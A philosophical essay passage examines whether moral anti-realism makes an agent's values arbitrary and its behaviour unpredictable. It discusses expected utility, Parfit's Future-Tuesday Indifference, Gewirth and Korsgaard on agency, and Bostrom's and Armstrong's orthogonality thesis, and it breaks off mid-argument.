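# Moral anti-realism, arbitrary values and the prediction of what an agent will do

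## What does it mean to call an agent's values arbitrary?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what makes them true if they are. Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices, where an agent is anything that can deliberate and act. If no moral truth makes an agent's desires right or wrong, those desires look arbitrary, and it can seem to follow that nobody could predict what the agent will do. Whether that does follow depends largely on what "arbitrary" means, and on a few terms from both subjects that people often use loosely.

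### Moral realism and four ways of denying it

A moral realist takes the sentence "torture is wrong" at face value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts, as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts must not depend on human thought and practice. With that addition, moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, so torture would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

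Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism, and there is more than one place to start denying.

Error theorists agree with realists that "torture is wrong" ascribes a property, wrongness, to torture. But they think nothing has that property, so the sentence is untrue, just as "my dog is a unicorn" is untrue. J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, thought that a demand on our conduct written into the universe would be too strange to exist. Error theorists don't conclude that torture is fine, because "torture is permissible" is also a moral claim and is untrue for the same reason.

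Expressivists think realists misread the sentence "torture is wrong" as a description, when a person who says it is only expressing an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with A. J. Ayer's treatment of stealing. Applied to torture, his treatment would make the sentence equivalent to something like "Torture!!" said in a special tone of disapproval. On this view, there is no property of wrongness to look for. But a speaker can say "if torture is wrong, then paying someone to torture is wrong" without disapproving of anything, and expressivists have put a lot of work into explaining such sentences. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" is one attempt, which tries to justify calling moral sentences true while still explaining them only in terms of attitudes.

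A subjectivist accepts that "Torture is wrong" is true but holds that somebody's attitudes make it true. In the simplest version, the sentence means "I disapprove of torture". In others, the attitudes belong to a whole society. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks. Its value of, say, $1000 does depend on what we think, because if we all thought it was worth more, it would be. A subjectivist thinks wrongness depends on attitudes in the same way.

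Constructivists also accept moral truths, and they think these truths come from the practical standpoint, the point of view of an agent who values things and has to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes these truths as constituted by what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. So "torture is wrong" is true if it follows from the practical standpoint. Humean constructivists start from the values an agent actually has. On their view, the claim is true for people whose concern for others commits them to it, but might not be true for an agent with no such concern. Kantian constructivists start from agency as such, and argue that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to the claim.

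Philosophers use the labels "realism" and "anti-realism" differently. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao uses "realism" for any view on which there are moral truths in a demanding sense of "truth", so subjectivists and constructivists count as realists. On the stricter definition of realism, they are anti-realists because the moral truths they accept depend on attitudes or on a standpoint.

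Anti-realism is also different from relativism. Someone who believes that different castes have different duties, and that this is simply a fact about the universe, is both a relativist and a realist.

### Utility functions and goals

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function: an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers options with higher expected value. The expected value, or expected utility, of an act *A* is

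$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where *U(o)* is the utility of an outcome *o* and *P_A(o)* is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *A*. Multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, then add up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If she takes it, she ends up dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she either gets wet (utility 0) or walks dry and free (utility 10), so leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She therefore takes it. The calculation depends on both her utilities and her probabilities. If the chance of rain were 30%, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 7, and she would leave it even though her wants were the same.

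The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how to assign numbers to a person's preferences by offering her gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and adjust the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5, and both sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

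In general, the zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as they can for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but nothing else can. If all the walker's utilities are doubled and increased by 3, the comparison becomes 13 against 11, so taking the umbrella is still better. But the relative distances between utilities do matter. If she assigns 4 to dry and encumbered, 2 to wet and 8 to dry and free, she ranks the three outcomes in the same order as before, yet leaving the umbrella is now better by 4.4 to 4 at the original 60% chance of rain. Two people can therefore rank the outcomes the same way and still act differently on the same forecast.

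Utility measures how strongly an agent pursues one thing compared with others. It is not itself something the agent is after, like pleasure or money. *Utility function*, an explainer on the website LessWrong, gives the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream. The agent wants the ice cream, not utility. The preferences need not be selfish. If a person would rather give to charity than eat a lavish dinner, the charity has a higher score in their utility function. Expected utility theory puts very little restriction on what goes into the function. It covers how preferences should fit together and leaves aside which desires are appropriate. It is so permissive that, with enough freedom in describing the outcomes, one can fit a utility function to any behaviour.

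The walker wants to be dry for its own sake, or near enough, but she wants the umbrella only because it keeps her dry. Being dry is a final goal and having the umbrella is an instrumental goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains final goals as the ones to which an agent tailors everything else it does. In the argument about prediction, an agent's values are its final goals.

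### Four senses of "arbitrary"

In everyday speech, people who call something arbitrary are usually complaining that it lacks a justification it ought to have. In mathematics, "an arbitrary number" is a number that could be anything. Both uses are correct but very different, and there are other uses in between.

A retired surveyor might collect blue buttons for their own sake, not to wear or sell them. He values the Saturday bus to the flea market, his magnifying glass and his shallow drawers only instrumentally, because they help him collect the buttons. A visitor who calls this desire for buttons arbitrary might mean any of four things.

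(a) *No fact independent of attitudes requires the value.* A surveyor who wants blue buttons would have made no error if he had wanted green ones instead, and a shopper who ignores buttons altogether makes no error either. This is a claim about justification, and a moral realist can readily accept it about buttons, because realists believe in moral facts about things like torture and promises, not about which buttons to want. The anti-realist makes the same claim about moral values.

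(b) *No regular cause produced it.* Suppose the surveyor's father was a tailor who let him sort the button tin as a boy, and that children who do this are more likely than others to take to buttons. Then his passion has a regular cause and is not arbitrary in this sense, even though no fact requires it. It would be arbitrary in this sense only if it had no connection to his upbringing, his brain or his circumstances, so that a man identical to him until the desire appeared could just as easily have come to want thimbles.

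(c) *He can change it at will.* The surveyor's values would be arbitrary in the sense of being up to him if he could stop wanting blue buttons and start wanting brass thimbles just by deciding to. He can decide to skip the market this Saturday, but that doesn't show he can change what he wants. A visitor who tells him "you could just as well collect thimbles" may mean that he could make this change, or only that thimbles would be no worse a thing to want, which is again a claim about justification.

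(d) *It was equally likely to be anything.* This sense concerns probability, so it depends on what an observer knows. A stranger might know only that a certain man has a final goal, and think it exactly as likely to be blue buttons as money, grandchildren, thimbles or an exact count of the gravel chips on his drive. Her prior, meaning the probability she gives each hypothesis before looking at the evidence, is then flat. The man's neighbour, who has seen the drawers, doesn't consider all these goals equally likely.

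Something can be arbitrary in one sense but not in another. The price of a diamond depends on people's attitudes, but it has causes, its owner cannot raise it by deciding to, and a jeweller can usually guess it fairly well. A fair die is equally likely to land on any face, but the result has a physical cause and nobody can change it by deciding to.

### From anti-realism to unpredictability

The argument that moral anti-realism makes agents unpredictable goes like this:

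1. There are no moral facts that hold independently of anyone's attitudes.
2. So an agent's utility function is whatever the agent happens to want.
3. So the utility function could be anything.
4. So nobody can predict what the agent will do.

Read quickly, this sounds like one thought in four wordings. What holds it together is the word "arbitrary", which fits at every line. But step 1 only gives us values that are arbitrary in sense (a): no independent moral fact requires them. By step 4 they have to be arbitrary in some way that leaves an observer without anything to go on. The phrase "could be anything" in step 3 sits comfortably with both. It might mean that no moral fact rules any utility function out. It might mean that an observer has no more reason to expect one than another. (It also resembles the orthogonality thesis of Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, that more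 or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.)

To see what the last step needs, suppose that on a Friday evening an observer who knows about the surveyor's buttons and the market guesses where he will be the next morning. Learning that no fact independent of attitudes requires anyone to want blue buttons would give her no reason to change her guess. But if she learned that his wants have no regular connection with his history or make-up, what she knows about his father's shop would be useless to her. If he could swap his wants at will, knowing how he spent eleven years of Saturdays might not help her predict this one. And if she had never met him and every possible goal were equally probable, she would have no basis for a guess.

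So step 4 requires (b), (c) or (d), and anti-realism doesn't contain any of them. Error theorists, expressivists, subjectivists and constructivists disagree about what "torture is wrong" means and what, if anything, makes it true. A person can accept any of these four views and still know nothing about where a particular agent's attitudes came from, how easily they shift, or how common they are.

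Many anti-realists insist that our values have causes. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce are known for "debunking" arguments, which try to undermine moral intuitions by tracing them to processes, usually evolution, that we have no grounds for thinking are reliable guides to truth. Such an argument needs moral attitudes to have a traceable cause, so it uses the denial of (b) as a premise in a case for (a). *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (Maclure 2020) defends a Humean constructivism that also recognises evolutionary pressures in the emergence of human morality.

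Moral anti-realism need not mean that people can change their values at will. Popular discussion often pictures the anti-realist as someone for whom right and wrong are whatever suits them that day, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no professional philosopher holds this view, and that nobody thinks morality is non-objective in the way that picking a favourite ice cream flavour is. Even a favourite flavour may not be a choice, since people choose which ice cream to buy, but it is much less clear that they choose which flavour they like. An expressivist who calls torture wrong is voicing disapproval, and nothing in expressivism implies that she could stop disapproving by deciding to. If a whole society's attitudes make "torture is wrong" true, one member cannot change that by deciding to, just as one buyer cannot reset the price of diamonds.

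We can't infer how common a goal is from the fact that no moral truth forbids it. No moral truth forbids devoting one's life to counting gravel chips, yet hardly anyone does. Moral facts alone wouldn't make conduct easier to predict either. If they don't depend on what we think, we can all be mistaken about them, and an agent could want something other than what they require. A realist predicting what the surveyor will do on Saturday would use the same evidence as anyone else, such as the drawers and the bus timetable.

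## If there are no moral facts, is an agent's utility function simply whatever it wants?

Step 2 of the argument from anti-realism to unpredictability is that an agent's utility function is whatever the agent happens to want. This could be a description of agents, or it could be a norm, meaning either that an agent is permitted to want anything or that it should pursue whatever it wants.

### The description and the norm

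Read as a description, the sentence is close to a definition, because the numbers in a utility function record what an agent prefers and how strongly. This holds even if moral realism is correct. Suppose there is a moral fact that the surveyor ought to sell his buttons and give the money to a hospital. The buttons still get the high numbers if he doesn't care about the hospital, and if he does, the hospital gets a high number only because he cares. So on this reading step 2 is true, but not because of anti-realism.

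An agent's utility function isn't quite the same as whatever it wants, because some people's wants don't fit any utility function. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) mentions someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A utility function would have to assign X a higher number than Y, Y a higher number than Z, and Z a higher number than X, which is impossible.

The norm is a different kind of claim, and a complete list of someone's wants doesn't seem to settle it. *Realism and Rationality*, a post by Ben Garfinkel on LessWrong, has an example. A man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize. The prize is a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. If we count a year of torture as −1, a year of the pleasure as +1 and the lollipop as ℓ, the expected value of accepting is

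$$-1 + \frac{1}{10^{12}}\left(10^{12} + \ell\right) = \frac{\ell}{10^{12}}$$

which is very slightly above zero. A decision theorist who believes in maximising the expected fulfilment of desires thinks he should accept, and one who believes in avoiding risk thinks he shouldn't, since he is almost certain to get the torture and nothing else. If "he should accept" only meant "accepting maximises the expected fulfilment of his desires", the first theorist would be stating a tautology and the second an obvious falsehood. They seem to be having a real disagreement, so "should" must mean something else here.

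A utility function can't settle that disagreement. If the man turns the offer down, we can correctly describe his choice with a function in which the later years of pleasure count for less than the early ones, but the theorists would still disagree about whether he chose well.

### Does "do what you want" follow?

Garfinkel was writing about the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong and shares an interest in reasoning well. Many of its members call themselves anti-realists, by which he means they deny that there are any facts about what anyone should do or believe. This is a broader claim than moral anti-realism. Yet he found the same people treating some claims about what we should do as correct, in particular that we should do whatever best fulfils our own preferences. One popular series of posts attacks the idea of "shoulds", pointing out that nobody has the authority to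 ordain right and wrong, and then tells readers to "just do what you want".

Garfinkel objects that if there are no facts about what we should do, then it isn't a fact that we should do what we want. It makes as much sense to conclude that we should maximise everyone's pleasure, do the opposite of what we want, or open souvenir shops. He adds that he may be misunderstanding the series.

A commenter under the post answered that this kind of talk is shorthand. When a physicist says that two things happened at the same time, we take her to mean roughly the same time as measured by someone on Earth, and we don't accuse her of forgetting relativity. Similarly, a person who says we should update our beliefs by Bayes' rule may mean that this produces the most accurate beliefs, that accurate beliefs will serve us well, and that he favours doing so.

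Another commenter distinguished "being Bayesian will help you understand the world, if that is your goal" from "you should be Bayesian whatever your goals are". He thought only the second commits anyone to realism. Garfinkel replied with an example. Alice says that meat is the most effective source of protein, so if you want protein you should eat meat. Bob, who cares about animals, says people shouldn't eat meat however much they want protein. If Alice can understand Bob as disagreeing with her advice, then her advice must mean more than that meat is the most effective source of protein. The commenter thought the extra meaning could be a hidden assumption that the listener has ordinary goals. Jumping off a cliff without a parachute is a quick way to feel excited, but it is bad advice for people who want excitement, because they also want to live.

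The replies show how anti-realists can keep giving advice without contradicting themselves, but they don't support the inference Garfinkel was attacking. Read as shorthand, "just do what you want" means something like "you'll get more of what you want by going after it, and I'm all for that". Whether the first half is true depends on how the world works, and an anti-realist might well not share the attitude in the second half, for instance if she is talking to someone who wants to hurt people.

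Moral facts wouldn't necessarily settle what to do either. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines two communities with different normative vocabularies. Killing one person to save five falls under one community's word for what to do, and letting the five die falls under the other's. Both communities could know everything about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill the one. (Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, but here each community has its own idea of what to judge by.)

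### Condemning other people's values without moral facts

An anti-realist who wants to defend the norm "you may want whatever you like" needs a further argument, and some anti-realists can't give one. An error theorist about morality rejects the norm along with every other moral claim. She can agree that nothing forbids the surveyor's hobby, just as nothing forbids parking in a country without parking laws, but that doesn't give him a right to it. She can still accept advice whose force comes from what a person wants. Mackie, for example, didn't object to telling someone to catch a bus if he wants to reach the market.

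Expressivists can go further, because people have attitudes towards each other's values. Blackburn has often discussed sentences that sound realist, such as "kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if we all approved of it". On his account, the speaker is using her present attitudes to disapprove of the kicking in an imagined world where everyone, including her, approves of it. Allan Gibbard, another leading expressivist, treats judgments about what people ought to do as something like plans, including plans for situations the planner will never be in. On this view, if I think that a torturer ought to stop, I am planning to stop if I am ever in his position, with his tastes.

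So "people may want whatever they want" is itself an attitude, a very tolerant one, and an expressivist need not have it. Her condemnation is only one more attitude, as a critic may complain, and it won't move anyone who doesn't share it, but a realist's condemnation might not move the torturer either. Some realists also use the expressivists' strategy. Reductive realists, who take moral properties to be nothing over and above natural ones, often face the objection that their view allows two conflicting moral judgments to both be true. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that they can answer by copying the expressivists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant.

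### Coherence as the only test

Parfit sets out several theories of what a person has most reason to do, which differ in how much they require of the person's desires. The least demanding is the Instrumental Theory, on which we have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires. It applies only to the choice of means. David Hume, who inspired this tradition, wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, but he allowed that a desire can be called unreasonable if it rests on a false belief.

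Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is close to this, but she starts from what a person judges to be a reason, not from passing desires. A man with a gangrenous leg can want to live and also want to keep the leg, even if he knows he can't do both. But if he thinks he has conclusive reason to live, and knows that amputation is the only way, he can't also think he has no reason at all to have the operation. Street holds that this constraint is part of what it is to judge that one has a reason. On her account, he has reason to do whatever follows from his values and the facts once he has resolved such conflicts.

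This means a person can be wrong about his own reasons, so even the most permissive constructivists don't think whatever someone wants at the moment is beyond criticism. Street thinks we find ourselves with our values, largely because of evolution and upbringing, whereas Jean-Paul Sartre thought we freely choose them. But she doesn't think coherence forces everyone towards the same values, and a person with very strange ones could pass every test she sets.

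Coherence might also fail to give an answer where we would expect one. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes agents who make conflicting judgments about their reasons. The constructivist seems to have to say that such an agent has no reason to take any of the available options. But if the surveyor judged both that he must go to the market and that he must stay at home, it would be odd to conclude that he had no reason to do either.

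### What the agent would want on reflection

Bernard Williams gave an influential example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams thought it would be odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, although he wants to. In Williams's view, a person has a reason to do something only if he could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations he already has. Williams called these "internal" reasons and doubted that there were any others.

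Correcting the man's belief changes what he wants to do with the bottle but not his final goals, because he never wanted to drink petrol for its own sake. In decision theory terms, his probabilities were wrong, but his utilities didn't need to change. On Williams's account, sound deliberation can also add or remove desires, since it includes imagining things vividly and working out how one's projects fit together. But it has to start from the person's existing motivations. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him cruel or selfish, but Williams denied that he has a reason to treat her better if no sound deliberation would lead him there from his own motivations.

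Michael Smith agrees that reasons depend on what we would want after ideal deliberation, but he expects deliberation to lead everyone to the same desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which requires having all the relevant true beliefs and a coherent, unified set of desires. He thinks our talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would converge in their desires about what to do in given circumstances. If they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about. Smith takes some encouragement from the way moral argument tends to bring people into agreement. On his view, what is right depends on what people would want if they were fully rational, rather than on what they happen to want now.

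The evidence for convergence is weak. People who come to agree after an argument already have a lot in common, including a human body, a childhood and usually some concern for others. We can therefore infer little from their agreement about what a creature without these things would want after thinking it over.

Parfit raised another difficulty for what he called the Deliberative Theory, which says that we have most reason to do what would satisfy the desires we would have if we knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Someone might know the facts and still prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A defender could reply that such a person can't be thinking clearly. If the defender means this is true by definition, they have already decided that some desires are irrational in themselves. The reply could instead be a prediction about what clear thinkers want, but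 Parfit thought it hard to know whether that prediction is right.

Some anti-realists say that the truth about what to do is whatever they would conclude at the end of their reflection. To Joe Carlsmith, this sounds too unconstrained, because their reflection could veer towards "maximize bricks!" and, if it kept going that way, maximizing bricks would be the right answer. How much reflection constrains the answer depends on where the reflection starts and what rules it follows.

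An observer predicting what the man with the bottle will do should be careful about using idealised wants at all. He is about to drink petrol, and the fact that he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was helps her predict his next move only if she also expects him to realise this before he drinks, perhaps by smelling it.

### Can agency itself commit an agent to certain values?

Kantians think reflection is much less open-ended than this. Walden describes a debate among constructivists over whether practical reasoning "as such" yields anything substantive. Christine Korsgaard holds that it commits every reasoner to Kant's Categorical Imperative, the principle of acting only on maxims that one could will as universal law, and that we can derive specific duties from this principle. Street denies that practical reasoning as such commits reasoners to much.

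Korsgaard begins with the fact that we can step back from our desires and ask whether to act on them. To answer, we need reasons, and she thinks these come from how we understand ourselves, for example as a parent, a teacher or a collector. We can give up most of these identities, but we can't stop being creatures that need some such identity in order to act at all. Korsgaard calls this our humanity. She argues that if I value anything, I must value my humanity as the source of my reasons. She then argues that reasons are shareable by nature, so I must value humanity in other people as well.

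Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to get to a similar conclusion from even less. He asks what any agent must accept, on pain of contradiction, simply because it acts for purposes. If the surveyor were to go through the argument on his way to the market, it would run roughly like this:

1. I am taking the bus in order to get blue buttons.
2. I regard getting blue buttons as good, at least by my own standards, or I wouldn't be doing this.
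3. To achieve this or any other purpose I need freedom, which is control over what I do, and well-being, which includes life, health and whatever else acting requires.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them. Otherwise I would be accepting that other people may take away what I have just said I must have.
6. The ground of my claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes. If I based it on being a surveyor, I would have to accept that I'd have no such right if I weren't one, and step 5 doesn't let me accept that.
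7. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires an agent to act in accord with his own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people his actions affect. The argument doesn't depend on a moral fact independent of everyone's standpoint, because each step is something the agent must accept from his own point of view. Gewirth thought that a person who rejects the conclusion contradicts himself, whatever he wants.

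The step most people object to is the fifth. The surveyor needs his freedom, but it seems that he could say, "I need it, I'll fight to keep it, and I expect you to fight for yours." He would be treating his freedom as necessary without claiming that anyone else ought to respect it. If he never claims a right, step 7 can generalise only the claim that other agents also need their freedom and will want to defend it. Gewirth's supporters reply that he can't coherently treat something as indispensable while having no objection to other people taking it. But he does object, in that he wants them not to take it and will try to stop them. The argument doesn't seem to show that he must also think they have a reason of their own to leave him alone.

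David Enoch, a moral realist, attacked the whole strategy in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that being an agent involves being committed to certain values. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks those commitments. Someone who learns that he can't be an agent without valuing humanity can still ask why he should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent. Showing that a commitment is part of agency establishes what counts as an agent, but he may still wonder whether he has any reason to be one, just as someone can know the rules of chess and wonder whether he has any reason to play.

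Kantians answer that agency differs from chess because nobody can leave it. Even asking "why be an agent?" is looking for a reason, which is what agents do. Enoch partly agrees. In a passage that Garfinkel quotes, he writes that we can stop deliberating about particular things but may not be able to stop deliberating altogether. But he denies that being unable to leave a game gives us a reason to play it well. Someone forced to sit at a chessboard for life could push the pieces around without caring about checkmate.

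Enoch's objection seems to succeed against Korsgaard's and Gewirth's attempts to show that everyone has a reason to respect other people. Part of their project survives, because an agent that acts for purposes does have to care about some means to them. But even if the Kantians were completely right, they would only have shown that an agent who ignores other people's rights is contradicting himself. People often live with contradictions, and proving to the surveyor that he had contradicted himself would not physically prevent him from pushing someone off the bus.

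### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Parfit thought that a desire could be irrational even if it rests on no false belief and fits with everything else a person wants. This claim is part of his Critical version of the theory of reasons, and his case for it begins with the reasons we usually give. If I am reading a book, my reason is rarely that I want to read it. It is more likely that the book is witty, or that it explains something. The reason lies in some feature that makes the book worth reading, which suggests that a desire might be irrational if its object is in no respect worth wanting. Parfit's example is someone who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time, though he knows he won't enjoy it or benefit from it in any way, and will very much want it to stop.

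In Parfit's most famous example, a man cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he doesn't care about those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he cares about it as much as anyone would. Before that, he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and doesn't think that pain hurts less on them. Parfit concluded that this pattern of concern is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains.

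If the man's preferences really change at midnight, we can criticise him without appealing to Parfit's claims about what is worth wanting. On Monday he would pay a small fee to swap a mildly painful operation on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday. When he wakes up on Tuesday, he would pay another fee to swap back. He ends up with the operation he started with and is two fees poorer. As Richard Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street sees the man's earlier and later selves as at war, almost as if someone else takes over his body once a week.

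Street therefore considers a man who is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Such a man can be perfectly coherent. We could give him a utility function that adds up the pain on every day except Tuesday and puts a minus sign in front:

$$U = -\sum_{d \neq \text{Tuesday}} p_d$$

where *p_d* is the amount of pain on day *d*. Ten units of pain on a Tuesday get a utility of 0, and one unit on a Wednesday gets −1, so he prefers the Tuesday. Nothing in expected utility theory counts against him. He is also easy to predict, if one has a calendar.

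Street argues that this man, whom she calls Indy, seems irrational only because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. In her version, a strange evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment a Buddhist monk might have on hot coals, noticing it without being distressed. He no longer seems obviously mistaken to schedule his operation for a Tuesday.

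Chappell thinks that Street has changed the example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way of telling the time, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. So his preferences might have nothing to do with Tuesdays as such. He might just prefer to have pains when they won't make him suffer, as most of us would. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions on a machine that can produce any experience. One is intense suffering on Tuesday, with brainwashing that makes him believe it is Wednesday and stops him from detaching himself from the pain. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

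This is a good objection to using Indy's calm as the defence. It doesn't show that a man who picks the Tuesday session has made an error, and Chappell himself says the verdict rests on intuition. An anti-realist can explain the intuition without supposing that it detects anything. Animals that stopped minding injury every seventh day would tend to leave fewer descendants, so we'd expect to find such indifference bizarre whether or not some fact made it a mistake. Street's debunking argument against realism works the same way, and Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to realism, says he knows of no successful answer to it. But this kind of argument only removes the intuition's support for Parfit. Someone who is more certain that agony matters on Tuesdays than of any theory about evolution and values can reasonably keep Parfit's conclusion.

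### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula is harder to accept than the example of Indy, who harms only himself. This Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, wants above all to make other people suffer. He has thought it through, knows exactly what torture is like for his victims, and has no other values that conflict with this aim.

Street accepts that a fully coherent Caligula is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people. Many philosophers treat this as a refutation of her view. She replies that he would be much stranger than the cruel people we know, who usually have false beliefs about their victims or care about other things that their cruelty damages. Real torturers may therefore be mistaken by their own standards. We can also have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, because on her view each person's reasons come from their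 own values.

Gibbard is not a realist either, but as an expressivist he can say that Caligula ought not to torture anyone, because an expressivist can rule out torture for every situation, including being Caligula. Korsgaard would deny that Caligula is coherent, since he values his own ends while treating his victims' humanity as worthless. Smith would have to show that a fully informed and coherent Caligula would no longer want to make people suffer. So several philosophers who reject moral facts independent of every standpoint also deny that all sets of values are equally good.

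They disagree with Street about whether Caligula has a reason to stop. All of them could accept the same account of what he wants, and none of them should expect him to act differently because of this disagreement. If Korsgaard is right, his reasoning contains a flaw that he could in principle discover. Whether discovering it would change what he wants depends on how his capacity to reason is connected to his goals.

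## Can any values go with any level of capability?

Step 3 of the argument from anti-realism to unpredictability is that an agent's utility function could be anything. Suppose that getting better at reasoning would eventually stop Caligula from wanting people to suffer. Then step 3 would be false of very capable agents, and anyone who knew how capable an agent was would already know something about what it wanted.

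Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. By "intelligence" he means capability, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't require having sensible ends. So a machine could plan better than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

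### The exceptions, and a narrower version

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated set of goals. Bostrom adds that an agent only really has a goal if the goal affects its decisions, and that this may require some intelligence. An agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might also not stay intelligent for long.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, went further and called the thesis false if taken literally. His *General Purpose Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. It is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy. An agent won't get much done if it needs twenty years to check what its goal is, or five planets' worth of material to write it down.

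Armstrong therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves out stupid agents because we can always make a clever one less capable. He also makes no claim about how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent. For agents that people could actually build, he makes the still weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their possible goals very little.

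### What a denier has to believe

Armstrong's case starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal we plug into it. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines giving an agent like it some goal G and the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G there. If the super-agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though its designer isn't. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for at least one goal G:

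1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a thorough knowledge of AI.
4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
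6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce a highly efficient agent that pursues G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong says the later claims follow from claim 1 and only show how strong it is. He finds claim 4 especially hard to reconcile with what we know about people.

Someone determined to deny the thesis could accept some of these claims. Claim 2 concerns a being with unlimited intelligence and goal G, which she thinks can't exist. She could also say that a society that devoted itself to paperclips under a tyrant's threat would want them only as a means of survival. But then she has to explain why nobody could build a machine that plans as well as that society and wants paperclips for their own sake. Claims 6 and 7 are hard for her for the same reason, since she needs an obstacle that arises every time, whatever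 the training.

Armstrong also points to the range of goals people already have. Humans include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants", and he thinks we could build an AI with any goal that even one person has ever had. Intelligent people don't seem to be alike in character either. He describes Darwin as humanitarian and Newton as vindictive. His examples are a few hand-picked scientists, so they show that great ability can go with very different characters, but not how often it does.

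Armstrong stays out of the debate over moral realism, but remarks that a moral anti-realist might find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need defending. If there are no moral facts, an agent can't discover one by becoming more intelligent. That seems right, but something other than moral facts could still connect capability with goals. Armstrong mentions András Kornai, who starts from Gewirth's argument for respecting other agents' rights, an argument that doesn't depend on moral facts.

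### Would moral realism defeat the thesis?

If there are moral facts, it is natural to expect a very intelligent agent to find them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), another post on Philosophical Disquisitions, lays out the objection roughly like this:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
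3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some final goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

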